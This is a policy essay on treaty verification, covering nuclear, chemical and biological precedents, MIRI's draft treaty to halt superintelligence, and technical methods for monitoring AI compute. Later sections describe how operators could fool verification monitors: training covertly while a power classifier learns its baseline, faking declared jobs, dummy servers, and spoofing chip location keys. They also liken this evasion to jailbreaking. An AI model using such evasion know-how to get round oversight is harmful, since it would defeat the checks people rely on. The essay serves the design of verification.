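Members without nuclear weapons must keep at least the IAEA safeguards they had when the treaty took effect. If a member had an Additional Protocol in force by then, this treaty also requires the member to keep it. But a member that had only a comprehensive safeguards agreement does not have to add a protocol.

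The text contains much less detail on verifying disarmament. It requires the members to designate a "competent international authority" later, which will negotiate with a state that gives up its weapons and verify their elimination. At their first meeting, in June 2022, the members set a limit of ten years for any nuclear-armed state that joins to destroy its weapons, but they did not name the authority.

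There was a sensible reason to wait, since detailed rules written without the governments that own warheads might have been unworkable. Those governments did not take part in the negotiations, and inspectors will need ways to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning its design. The disadvantage of waiting is that a nuclear-armed state thinking of joining could bargain over its own inspections, at a time when existing members would badly want it to join. West Germany and Japan had similar bargaining power over safeguards in 1970 and used it to limit where inspectors could go.

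### Why states hold out for better terms

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, offers a general reason why lasting agreements are hard to reach. The argument has four steps:

1. Before states can enforce a deal, they must choose one from several that would benefit them all, and they disagree about which is best.
2. If the chosen deal will last, even slightly better terms are worth a lot over time.
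3. Delay costs every side something, but each hopes that another will give way first.
4. The longer the deal will last, the more delay a state will therefore accept in order to get its preferred terms.

For example, suppose a government loses 5 units of benefit for each year without a deal, and winning the argument over inspections would give it 1 extra unit for each year the deal lasts. If the deal lasts 4 years, winning gives it 4 units, less than it loses from one year's delay. If the deal lasts 40 years, the government could hold out for almost eight years and still gain more than it lost, assuming it values later benefits as much as immediate ones.

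Earlier theorists had stressed that states keep their promises because they expect to deal with each other again. Fearon accepts this, but points out that the same expectation makes them bargain harder.

The United States and the Soviet Union had argued for six years about a complete ban on nuclear tests, and by early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering three on-site inspections a year while Washington wanted seven. Daley observes that neither number came from a technical expert. The two governments settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors. In the 1950s, American officials had been willing to wait for better terms. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued in a 1955 memo that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American arms production forever, and that the United States should not give up this advantage for little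 in return.

Fearon cautions against concluding too much from such cases. Governments may never start serious talks when they expect cheating to go undetected, so the negotiations historians can study leave out many cases in which verification was the main obstacle.

The theory implies that either order of agreement creates problems. If states negotiate a ban and its inspections together, they will bargain hard over the inspections and delay the ban, as they did for roughly two decades in the chemical weapons talks. If they agree on the ban first, a state that dislikes inspections may never have a reason to stop holding out against them. Russia and the United States could both hold out in this way on biological weapons, and Brazil can do so on the Additional Protocol.

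Negotiators can lower the stakes by making some terms easier to change. The NPT was first set to run for 25 years, and its members made it permanent only in 1995. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows technical changes through a simplified procedure. Deadlines can also help if governments believe they are real. Fearon writes that countries made the key concessions in the Kennedy Round of trade talks in 1967 only as the US president's authority to negotiate was about to expire. In trade talks over the following decades, governments let several such deadlines pass.

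### Do shallow treaties deepen?

In *The Transformational Model of International Regime Design*, Downs, Danish and Barsoom (2000) found little evidence that starting a treaty with many members and light obligations led to deeper cooperation. They looked mainly at environmental treaties. Many diplomats hope that a weak treaty will grow stronger as regular meetings and shared information build trust and its members accept stricter rules.

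High compliance with a shallow treaty is not very reassuring either. Downs and other colleagues argued in 1996, in work that Fearon discusses, that governments tend to promise only what they expect to be able to enforce. They may comply because the treaty requires little that they would not have done anyway. In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs makes the related point that when cooperation deepens, enforcement usually increases too.

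The biological convention fits this pessimistic view well. Nuclear safeguards fit it less well because they expanded from checks on individual reactors to checks on all of a country's nuclear material, and then to visits beyond declared facilities. But the Additional Protocol added access without adding penalties, and states could decline it. Environmental treaties are also an imperfect guide to arms control, where a government may fear being attacked if a neighbour cheats. The study doesn't rule out adding inspections after a ban, but it is a good reason not to assume they will follow.

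### Inspections that reveal too much

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain the rarity of arms control differently. According to Daley's account of their work, a state needs to see enough to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access may reveal weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in a war. If detecting cheating requires more access than the inspected state can safely allow, the two will not reach an agreement, even if both would be better off with fewer weapons.

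When an American envoy denied that inspectors would spy, Khrushchev compared them to a mouse in a room with cheese: "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese" (quoted by Fearon). More recently, Iran has had a similar fear that reports about its uranium could guide air strikes.

The problem is worst where permitted and forbidden work look alike and happen in the same buildings. Daley cites Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, with biotechnology, where a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Chemical plants fall in between. Managed access helped there because it reduced what inspectors learned about matters unrelated to treaty compliance.

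Mahley's objection to the biological protocol went further than this theory. He argued that even unlimited access would not reveal cheating, in which case protecting secrets better would not make the inspections work. This is a strong argument against expecting inspections to find every violation, but a weaker one against the supporters' more modest aim of making cheats nervous.

If Coe and Vaynman are right, it matters less than it seems whether inspections are agreed before or after a treaty takes effect, because inspections that are too dangerous 20 years later were probably too dangerous at the start. If governments had insisted on inspections for biological weapons in 1972, they might have got no ban. CBW Events credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread, despite its lack of inspectors. This is a serious argument for agreeing to a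 ban first when nobody yet knows how to inspect.

### A shock, and an agency able to use it

Late inspection rights seem to need an event that discredits the old system, as the discovery in Iraq did for nuclear safeguards. But such an event is not enough, since revelations about Iraq and the Soviet Union also helped to start the talks on biological weapons, which failed. In the autumn of 2001, a few weeks after Mahley's speech, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The US government still did not return to the protocol, and that December it called for an end to the Ad Hoc Group.

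Iraq's secret nuclear programme embarrassed the IAEA, which already had inspectors, lawyers and a governing board that could vote. Its staff could test environmental sampling while governments were still arguing, and the new protocol could build on existing agreements with each state. The OPCW likewise gained the power to name attackers after chemical weapons were used in Syria, because its members could vote for it. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectorate with an interest in reform and no trained staff to show what visits could achieve.

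This explanation does not fully account for the test ban. Its organisation has a trained staff, and North Korea's repeated nuclear tests were shocks, but the states that had not ratified could still block the treaty from taking effect. An agency is most useful where its members can act without unanimity, or where willing states can individually accept new inspection rights.

### Other reasons for the strong chemical annex

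The chemical negotiators fixed their inspections early, but they also had three advantages that could explain the strength of the result.

The end of the Cold War is probably the most important explanation. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, studied 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and counted 17 new ones with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. These figures suggest that the chemical convention was one of many agreements that benefited from a rare period of trust. But the count is rough. The study places the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of the 1970s in its era of independent inspection, although Mayhew and colleagues explain that the two sides verified those agreements only with satellites and other national intelligence. Counting new treaties also leaves out the spread of existing rights to more states,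 such as the 91 that brought Additional Protocols into force between 2001 and 2010. The Soviet Union had also accepted mandatory challenge inspections in 1987, before the Cold War ended. Good relations can't be a sufficient explanation either, because the biological talks also began in the 1990s and never produced inspection rights.

The major powers were also ready to give up chemical weapons. In 1985 Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the ageing American stockpile, and in June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop production and make deep cuts. This readiness helps explain the near-total access to declared weapons sites, but not why governments accepted challenge inspections at unrelated military bases. Nor does readiness to give up a weapon always lead to inspections. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the treaty that followed had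 no inspections. A government that has already given up a weapon may see little reason to pay for checks.

Experience with earlier inspections doesn't seem to make governments want them, though it improves the rules they write once they do. The chemical weapons negotiators could learn from the IAEA's routine safeguards and from the failure of those safeguards in Iraq. The biological weapons negotiators could learn from both the IAEA's safeguards and the chemical weapons inspections, yet they ended up with no inspection rights.

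None of these explanations rules out an effect of timing. The end of the Cold War may have made strong chemical weapons inspections possible, and the need to agree on them before the ban took effect may have made governments use the opportunity. With so few treaties to compare, the two effects are hard to separate.

### Scoring treaties by their verification

Wan, Miars and colleagues made a more systematic comparison at Uppsala University in April 2026. Their paper, *Trust but Quantify*, scores 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on six variables. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of access count most, with a weight of 2 each. Whether inspections start automatically and how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover have a weight of 1.5 each. The inspectors' independence and provisions for national intelligence methods count for less. Users of the online tool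 can change the weights and see how the ranking changes.

| Agreement | Score | On-site access in the text |
|---|---|---|
| START I (nuclear arms, 1991) | 58.69 | Detailed inspections of missile and bomber sites |
| New START (nuclear arms, 2010) | 56.84 | Inspections of missile and bomber bases |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | 53.74 | Inspections of missile bases and destruction sites |
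| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | 48.82 | IAEA inspections, with a time limit for disputes |
| Open Skies (1992) | 36.47 | Observation flights |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 18.82 | None |
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | 17.35 | Any station at any time |
| Seabed Treaty (1971) | 13.82 | Observation, with inspection by agreement |

The lowest scores in the table suggest a problem with the method. The Antarctic Treaty scores below a convention with no inspections, even though it lets its leading members send observers to every station on the continent at any time. Adding up the number of mechanisms and the phases they cover seems to hide the one right that an inspector would care about most. The scores also describe rights as written. Iran's deal ranks fourth although the United States left it after less than three years, and New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. The scores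 came out of a two-day research event, and the published summary gives none for the chemical convention or IAEA safeguards, the two systems that would matter most here.

Wan and colleagues found that agreements on high-risk weapons scored on average about 14 points higher than those on low-risk weapons, with many exceptions. They think political conditions explain the exceptions better than the danger of the weapon does. The superpowers could each demand to inspect the other and had similar amounts to hide, whereas treaties with many members had weaker verification even for equally dangerous weapons.

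The four highest scores all went to agreements that set out their inspections from the start. START I, for example, came with a 74-page inspection protocol. But three of the four were between Washington and Moscow, and the fourth had only eight participants, including the European Union, so the scores don't show how much of the advantage came from agreeing early and how much from having few participants.

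## The inspection terms of a draft AI halt treaty

The fullest published draft of an AI halt treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains 15 articles, with a commentary on each. It is meant to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people until researchers know how to do so safely. No government has adopted it, and Scher and colleagues call most of its numbers guesses.

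*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has nearly the same articles as the November draft but gives power to different governments. It creates an agency much like the OPCW, with a 15-member Executive Council. In the November draft, the Council starts with only the United States and China, which can admit others. Scher and colleagues argue that these two countries do most of the advanced AI work and that a small Council can change the rules faster.

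| | Web draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
| A challenge inspection goes ahead if | 8 of the 15 members vote for it | The whole Council agrees |
| A medium-sized training run may start if | The agency approves it, or lets 30 days pass without replying or asking for more time | American and Chinese inspectors at the site both approve it in writing |
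| Who sees the details of declared runs | The agency, unless it finds a violation | The agency's successor, a "technical body", and the United States and China |
| An amendment takes effect if | All parties accept it | The whole Council agrees |

### Terms fixed in the text

Article IV prohibits any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and limits further training of an existing model to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Below these limits, only runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP need approval before they start. The ban would have prohibited the training of some models that existed in 2025, such as China's DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

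To get approval, a developer must hand over all its training code and give inspectors supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site then check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, and either country's inspectors can refuse approval. This goes further than routine chemical and nuclear inspections, because the work can't start until the inspectors agree. It is also a lot to ask of other countries. A French company, for example, would have to open its code to two foreign governments, and the technical body may not withhold from either government anything it learns.

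Article V covers hardware and uses the H100, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, as its unit of computing power. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state must move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities and submit a register with locations, quantities and serial numbers. It must update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

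Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many. The paper estimates that these chips would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. The owner of a small unregistered cluster could therefore evade the duty to report a run, but completing a prohibited run would take much longer.

States must also accept continuous on-site verification at every declared facility. Before leaving, a state must give 12 months' notice and surrender its clusters or make them permanently unusable. This clause addresses a gap in the NPT, since North Korea kept its reactor and plutonium when it left. Scher and colleagues admit, however, that a determined government may not comply.

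Members may not sell AI chips to non-members without permission, which the technical body would normally refuse. This gives governments that want chips a reason to accept inspectors, an incentive the Additional Protocol mostly lacked. Taiwan is a special case because it makes most of the world's AI chips but many governments do not recognise it as a state. The paper suggests copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, under which the IAEA inspects Taiwan through an agreement that includes the United States.

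### Who can stop a challenge inspection

Any party may ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site. Scher and colleagues say they modelled this on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they reversed its voting rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. The November draft requires the whole Council to agree to an inspection, and nothing in the text bars the accused party from voting. As long as China and the United States are the Council's only two members, each can block any inspection on its own territory.

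Such a veto would also be lawful, unlike a refusal to admit chemical inspectors. The Council presumably needs the same agreement to find that a state has violated the treaty, so either of its founding members could block a finding against itself.

According to the paper, Washington and Beijing would each rely on their own intelligence services as well as on inspectors at declared sites. That may be realistic, since neither is likely to sign a treaty that lets others send inspectors to its military bases. But it leaves the right to inspect weakest in the two countries most able to break the treaty. The web draft is better on this point because no single state can block an inspection, although abstentions would in effect count as votes against inspecting, as in the nuclear test ban treaty.

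Once the Council has agreed, the draft requires the state to open the site within 24 hours, which is much faster than under the chemical convention. In the meantime, officials from another member may search people and vehicles leaving the site. A government could delete files in a day but would struggle to remove thousands of chips with their power and cooling equipment. Inspectors who got in would probably find a secret data centre, but it would be harder to find out what it had been used for, because 100,000 H100s could finish a prohibited run in under three hours.

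The draft omits most of the detailed rules in Part X of the chemical annex. It does not specify how much of the site inspectors may see, or whether the inspected state may shut down computers before inspectors enter. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors. The technical body is supposed to keep lists of approved inspectors, but no clause stops a state from withdrawing its approval once it learns that a team is coming.

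Each state can receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year unless the Council changes the number. No challenge inspection has ever taken place under the chemical convention, but 20 a year could still be too few. The paper also suggests checking aluminium smelters, which use enough electricity to disguise a data centre. If those visits counted as challenge inspections, a country with 20 smelters would use up its quota on them.

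### What the technical body decides

The draft says that inspectors must be able to tell what chips are doing, but leaves the choice of methods to the technical body. Article VII lists some candidates:

- inspectors and tamper-proof cameras;
- measurements of power, heat and network traffic;
- devices on the chips themselves, including some that could disable them remotely;
- declarations of the work done, with inspectors rerunning part of it to see if the results match.

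The technical body may also restrict how chips operate. Training a large model requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while running a finished model requires far less. Slowing the connections between groups of chips could therefore make training impractical while still allowing finished models to run. The paper acknowledges that research on all these methods is at an early stage.

Inspections of military and intelligence data centres are less intrusive, with more automated checks and less physical access for foreigners. The commentary acknowledges that other members may find this unfair. As in the chemical convention, inspections are least intrusive where a secret programme would most likely be.

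### The switch-off rule

If the technical body finds that current methods can't give enough assurance about what chips are doing, Article VII requires the operator to switch them off. Inspectors then check that the chips stay off, which is much easier than checking what they compute. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts when running, and a sharp fall in their electricity supply would be hard to fake.

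The chemical convention's missing equipment list hampered only the inspectors, so inspected states lost nothing by waiting. Under the switch-off rule, the owner of the chips loses money for as long as the inspection method is unfinished. At the paper's 2025 price, 100,000 H100s cost about $3 billion. If they last four years, each idle day wastes about $2 million of hardware, before counting lost customers. The owner therefore has a strong reason to offer inspectors more access or help develop a better method.

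The same pressure could lead the technical body to accept a bad method. Companies and hospitals that depend on AI services would want the chips back on too, and few of them would care how good the checks were. A government with few chips of its own might instead try to prolong a rival's shutdown.

The drafting is also a problem because, read literally, it would let the United States veto a finding that would switch off American chips. Chips in a data centre stay on until the technical body finds the methods inadequate, and each Council member can veto the body's decisions. Article VI is stricter for chip factories. Production stops wherever tracking is not in place and resumes only when the technical body declares the arrangements acceptable, so a veto would keep the factory closed.

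Negotiators could apply the factory rule to data centres and keep every cluster off until the technical body had approved a method for checking it. But if no method were ready when the treaty took effect, the rule would immediately shut down most of the world's AI services. Governments would probably refuse to ratify until the methods worked, which would delay the halt but also give them a reason to finish the methods.

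### What the Council can change

The training limits can't stay the same for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would take 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without telling anyone.

The Director-General, who heads the technical body, can therefore change the training limits, the size of a registered cluster or the boundaries of forbidden research at once if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Approval takes a majority vote in the web draft, but in the November draft any member can veto it. Under the November draft, if the United States and China disagree about a tighter limit, the looser one returns.

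In the November draft, the Council can also amend the articles. Its two members, the United States and China, can therefore agree to change even the terms fixed in the text, while other treaty members may recommend changes but have no vote. A two-member Council could respond quickly to new technology, but it is hard to see why India or France would sign a treaty that two other governments can rewrite.

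### The comparison with the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Scher and colleagues included specific numbers in their draft to make it concrete. They suggest that a real treaty might leave such details out, as the NPT did when it left inspections to later agreements between each country and the IAEA. Their account of the NPT is accurate, but they do not mention that West Germany and Japan used the delay to confine inspectors to strategic points, a limit that helped Iraq hide its weapons programme. They caution that a precedent shows only that a mechanism is feasible, which is a good reason not to copy the NPT in deferring inspection terms.

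Their draft is less like the NPT than they suggest. The NPT obliges a state to negotiate an inspection agreement, while the draft obliges it to accept continuous verification, and one technical body chooses the methods for every state. A government would find it harder to negotiate more lenient terms for itself, except at sensitive sites.

The comparison becomes dangerous if it leads negotiators to move the training limits or the 24-hour deadline into unfinished annexes. Annexes can work well, as the chemical convention's does, if governments agree on them before signing. The draft already relies on several unwritten annexes, including those that would define an AI chip and set out methods for monitoring chip factories.

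The NPT's drafters could also rely on the existing IAEA. No such body exists for AI, as *If Anyone Builds It* notes. The November draft has no equivalent of the chemical convention's Preparatory Commission, and none of its articles sets the number of states that must ratify the treaty before it takes effect.

### A halt in stages

Appendix C of the paper describes a slower route in six stages, which the authors call a hypothetical scenario and do not recommend outright:

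1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration on responsible AI, start tracking chips and fund research on verification. They also promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals and similar targets.
2. They tell each other in confidence, once a year, where their data centres are and what their most consequential AI systems can do. They also give notice of major training runs.
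3. They negotiate the ban and test ways of checking how chips are used.
4. The full agreement takes effect, including its inspections.
5. Researchers use the halt to work on making superintelligence safe.
6. The world builds it under joint supervision.

The ban and the inspections both begin in stage four, after the tests in stage three. Whatever the paper says about the NPT, the chemical weapons negotiators followed this same order. The early stages resemble the work on the nuclear test ban's monitoring network, which also started early.

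None of the stages has a date, and large-scale training continues through the first three. The web draft's notes advise against smaller first steps on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand. Scher (2025) added in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk at an event run by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, that a government expecting inspectors in a year might build a secret data centre before they came. A public, staged plan would give governments such advance notice of inspections.

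The paper also has a timetable for finding chips once the treaty is in force. It starts with the largest clusters, which are both the easiest to see and the quickest to train a prohibited model:

| Cluster size in H100s | Time needed to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Monitoring in place by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
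| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

For all but the largest clusters, inspectors should arrive about when the owner could finish a prohibited run. But the timetable does not fit Article V, which requires complete registers after 120 days. By the paper's estimate, many states would miss that deadline for small clusters without acting in bad faith, and inspectors would have trouble telling them from states that were hiding something.

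### Objections and the authors' replies

Scher and colleagues rightly argue that old chips still need to be tracked down even if new ones soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. A state that hides 10,000 H100s can still use them when the rest of the world has a hundred times as many. However, Scher concedes that small data centres will be hard to find, and that the United States and China might each divert some chips to a secret project.

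The ban on research attracts more criticism. People tell Scher that nobody could ever ban AI research, and he answers that governments already restrict research on nuclear weapons and other dangerous subjects, though he admits that the American legal precedents are unsettled. Checking compliance is even harder. The draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and auditors placed inside former AI companies, which Scher describes as throwing a bunch of methods at the problem and hoping that it works. The paper cites the Additional Protocol as a precedent for the interviews, but the chemical convention would be a better model because it expressly allows them.

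These checks assume that people do the research. The paper estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for inspectors to keep track of. Scher warned in August 2025 that inspection would be very different once AI systems did most of the work, because inspectors would then have to find out what existing models were being used for. That warning became more pressing in November 2026, when the British government said that AI development might soon need little or no human involvement.

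Other critics think the draft is too permissive because it leaves the chips in existence. A government that expelled the inspectors could start a forbidden run immediately. Scher and colleagues considered having the chips destroyed but wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI, and they rely on monitoring and the threat of enforcement to deter a breakout. Even with 100,000 H100s, a run 1,000 times the legal limit would take about four months, long enough for other states to notice and respond.

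Article XII allows members to sabotage or, as a last resort, bomb a data centre when there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence there. The paper argues that stating this openly makes the threat more effective and lets the treaty limit the use of force. It cites the air strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent, but the IAEA lost access to the bombed sites as a result of those strikes. Under the draft, an attack must end once members have verified that the dangerous work has stopped, but a government may not let anyone in to verify this just after a rival has bombed its data centre.

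The draft would also give governments a register of AI hardware and a reason to watch AI researchers, which an authoritarian government could abuse. Its drafters reply that without a halt, superintelligence could give unrivalled power to between one and ten people. This argument is less persuasive to someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away, and who would therefore see the surveillance as a harm with little benefit.

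Scher and colleagues agree with their critics that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, but they expect it to appear once leaders understand the danger.

### What governments proposed in late 2026

The most prominent government proposal is much vaguer. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The summit is due in Manchester that November, according to Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. The compact would rest on four commitments, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

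- people can control AI and step in when it goes wrong;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks;
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Only the commitment on independent experts resembles an inspection right. The announcement does not specify who would appoint them, whether they could enter a data centre or what would happen if a company refused. It sets no limit on training, so there is no halt to verify. More detail may follow, because the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, was due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026.

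A similar declaration by 22 countries that September called for mandatory checks on models before release, independent evaluation and the sharing of information about serious incidents, but set no common rules or penalties, according to *Австралия присоединилась к призыву 22 стран ввести международные меры безопасности для ИИ* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a report on a Russian technology site. Testing a model before release would also come too late for a halt, which has to stop the training itself.

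Britain intends to seek international agreement before it passes an AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain will need both the United States and China. But Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reported in September that a White House official said Washington would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. The MIRI draft can't work without a new body. The Manchester Compact might work without one, because a government could sign it and count its own regulator as the independent experts.

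## Which AI verification methods are ready to be written into a treaty

Governments can give inspectors the right to enter data centres before anyone has perfected their instruments. Nuclear safeguards set a precedent. When the IAEA adopted environmental sampling in the 1990s, it relied on a 1971 clause that let inspectors use other technically feasible methods. A procedure needs more preparation than a right of access. Before a treaty makes a certain power reading proof of illegal training, for example, someone must find out how often the reading is wrong and how easily an operator could fake it.

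Three studies rate verification methods that an AI halt could use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumed that well-funded governments would try to cheat, and concluded that most methods needed years of research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identified six methods that could each check compliance independently of the others. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) graded 20 mechanisms from "currently deployable" to "speculative", using published work rather than new tests.

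| Method | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues | Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers | Work must start early | Not one of the six | Near-term |
| Inspectors in data centres | Possible at once | Not one of the six | Deployable now |
| Power measurement | Difficult if a government is cheating | Sensors and analysis need research | Deployable now for rough detection |
| Network measurement and limits | Limits need only minor changes to existing technology | Measuring devices and analysis need research | Limits outside the chip are near-term |
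| Rerunning declared work | Needs computers that both sides trust | Needs trusted computers and better tests for faked code | Needs research |
| Mechanisms on the chip | Need better security against tampering | Unsolved technical problems and severe security risks | Metering needs research |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Likely to be effective | Whistleblower schemes are ready; interviews are fairly simple | Not rated |

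Ansari calls a method "near-term" if it needs engineering but no fundamental research. The methods closest to use mostly involve visiting places and talking to people, while those that would reveal what a chip is computing are further off. Scher and Thiergart point out that access can often make up for missing technology. The MIRI draft's switch-off rule is one example.

### Finding and counting the chips

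A chip register records who is supposed to have each AI chip, from its manufacture to its destruction, much as nuclear accounting does for uranium. Few factories make advanced chips, so registering new chips at the source is fairly practical, but millions have already been sold. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite estimates that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, enough for 100 clusters of 10,000 chips.

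Smugglers have probably moved some chips already. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to *Data Insights*, a series from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, roughly the price of 100,000 H100s.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) rates compulsory hardware inventories as hardly feasible at present because no central authority can demand them. A treaty would create that authority, so the low rating is a reason to negotiate a duty to provide inventories now. Negotiators could settle the format later.

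Inspectors can check a register by counting chips, reading serial numbers and installing cameras to show that nobody removes any, but they need to watch for fakes. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an American indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators sent real servers to China and set out dummies with copied labels and serial numbers for an inspection. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors with a right to switch on a random sample, rather than only look at the racks, would have exposed the dummies.

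Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send particular chips to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. The short deadline would make it hard to retrieve a chip that had been moved to another country. Data centres already replace faulty chips, so occasional requests should cause little disruption. Nobody uses this method for export controls yet, and a treaty would need a neutral place to receive the chips.

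A cheaper check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known location. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within two thousandths of a second must be within 300 kilometres. Engineers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. In March 2026 a US House committee unanimously backed the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips. The method works only while a chip is running and connected. It also depends on a secret key inside the chip, and someone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be elsewhere.

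None of these checks will find a data centre whose chips never entered the register. Satellites can help find large ones, and Koopmanschap and Barten put the practical limit at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, because larger sites usually need distinctive cooling equipment. In the one study behind this figure, a computer program identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that even 100,000 chips would escape detection if the owner actively hid the site, though hiding that many would be difficult.

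### Measuring what the chips do

At a declared data centre, inspectors know where the chips are but need to find out whether those chips are training a forbidden model. Power use is a promising clue because inspectors can measure it from outside the chip. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a Rogowski coil, a sensor that fits around a cable, to record 23.4 hours of current from chips that were idle, training models, or running finished ones (inference). A program learned the patterns of permitted work and flagged anything unfamiliar.

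The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short stretches of recording that contained prohibited training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. It caught all 188 attempts to hide training between periods of declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. This trial is an advance because Ansari had noted in April that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion.

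The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If each of 10,000 chips had its own monitor with that error rate, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. They would need a way to combine the readings before acting on them, and someone would have to test that method on a large cluster. More seriously, an operator could secretly run training while the monitor was learning what permitted work looks like. The monitor could then miss the same training later without raising an unusual number of alarms. Inspectors therefore need a right to supervise the recording that the monitor learns from. Negotiators could agree on this now, even if they left the choice of sensor open.

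*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that a power meter also can't confirm that the declared work took place. An operator might declare a large permitted job, skip it, and use the electricity for something else. Operators may also find other ways to disguise their work, a problem that *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) compares to jailbreaking, in which users word a request so that a safety filter fails to recognise it.

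*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record a time-stamped fingerprint of all data entering or leaving an AI cluster. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the data, and it changes if the data change. Inspectors can store these codes without reading a company's secrets, and later check whether the data the company shows them match. But the method covers only traffic on connections that inspectors know about.

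Slowing the connections between chips, as the MIRI draft would allow, could prevent some violations outright. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips, with fast connections only inside each group. Operators could install the limits without revealing their code. But researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication between chips. Ansari cites one project whose computers exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. If a treaty fixed a speed limit that is safe today, it might soon permit the training it was meant to stop.

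### Rerunning the declared work

Power and network readings are more useful if inspectors can check the operator's account of what the chips were doing. They can do this by repeating part of the work:

1. During a job, the operator regularly saves the state of the model and gives inspectors a fingerprint of each record.
2. The inspectors later choose some stretches of the job at random.
3. Computers that both sides trust repeat those stretches from the saved records.
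4. The inspectors compare the results with what the operator recorded.

Because the operator hands over the fingerprints first, it can't invent records after learning which stretches the inspectors have chosen. Choosing at random also limits how much the inspectors have to rerun. If 5 per cent of the records were false, rerunning 60 stretches would give them about a 95 per cent chance of choosing at least one false record. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes using this kind of sampling to check which models a data centre runs and whether it is training new ones.

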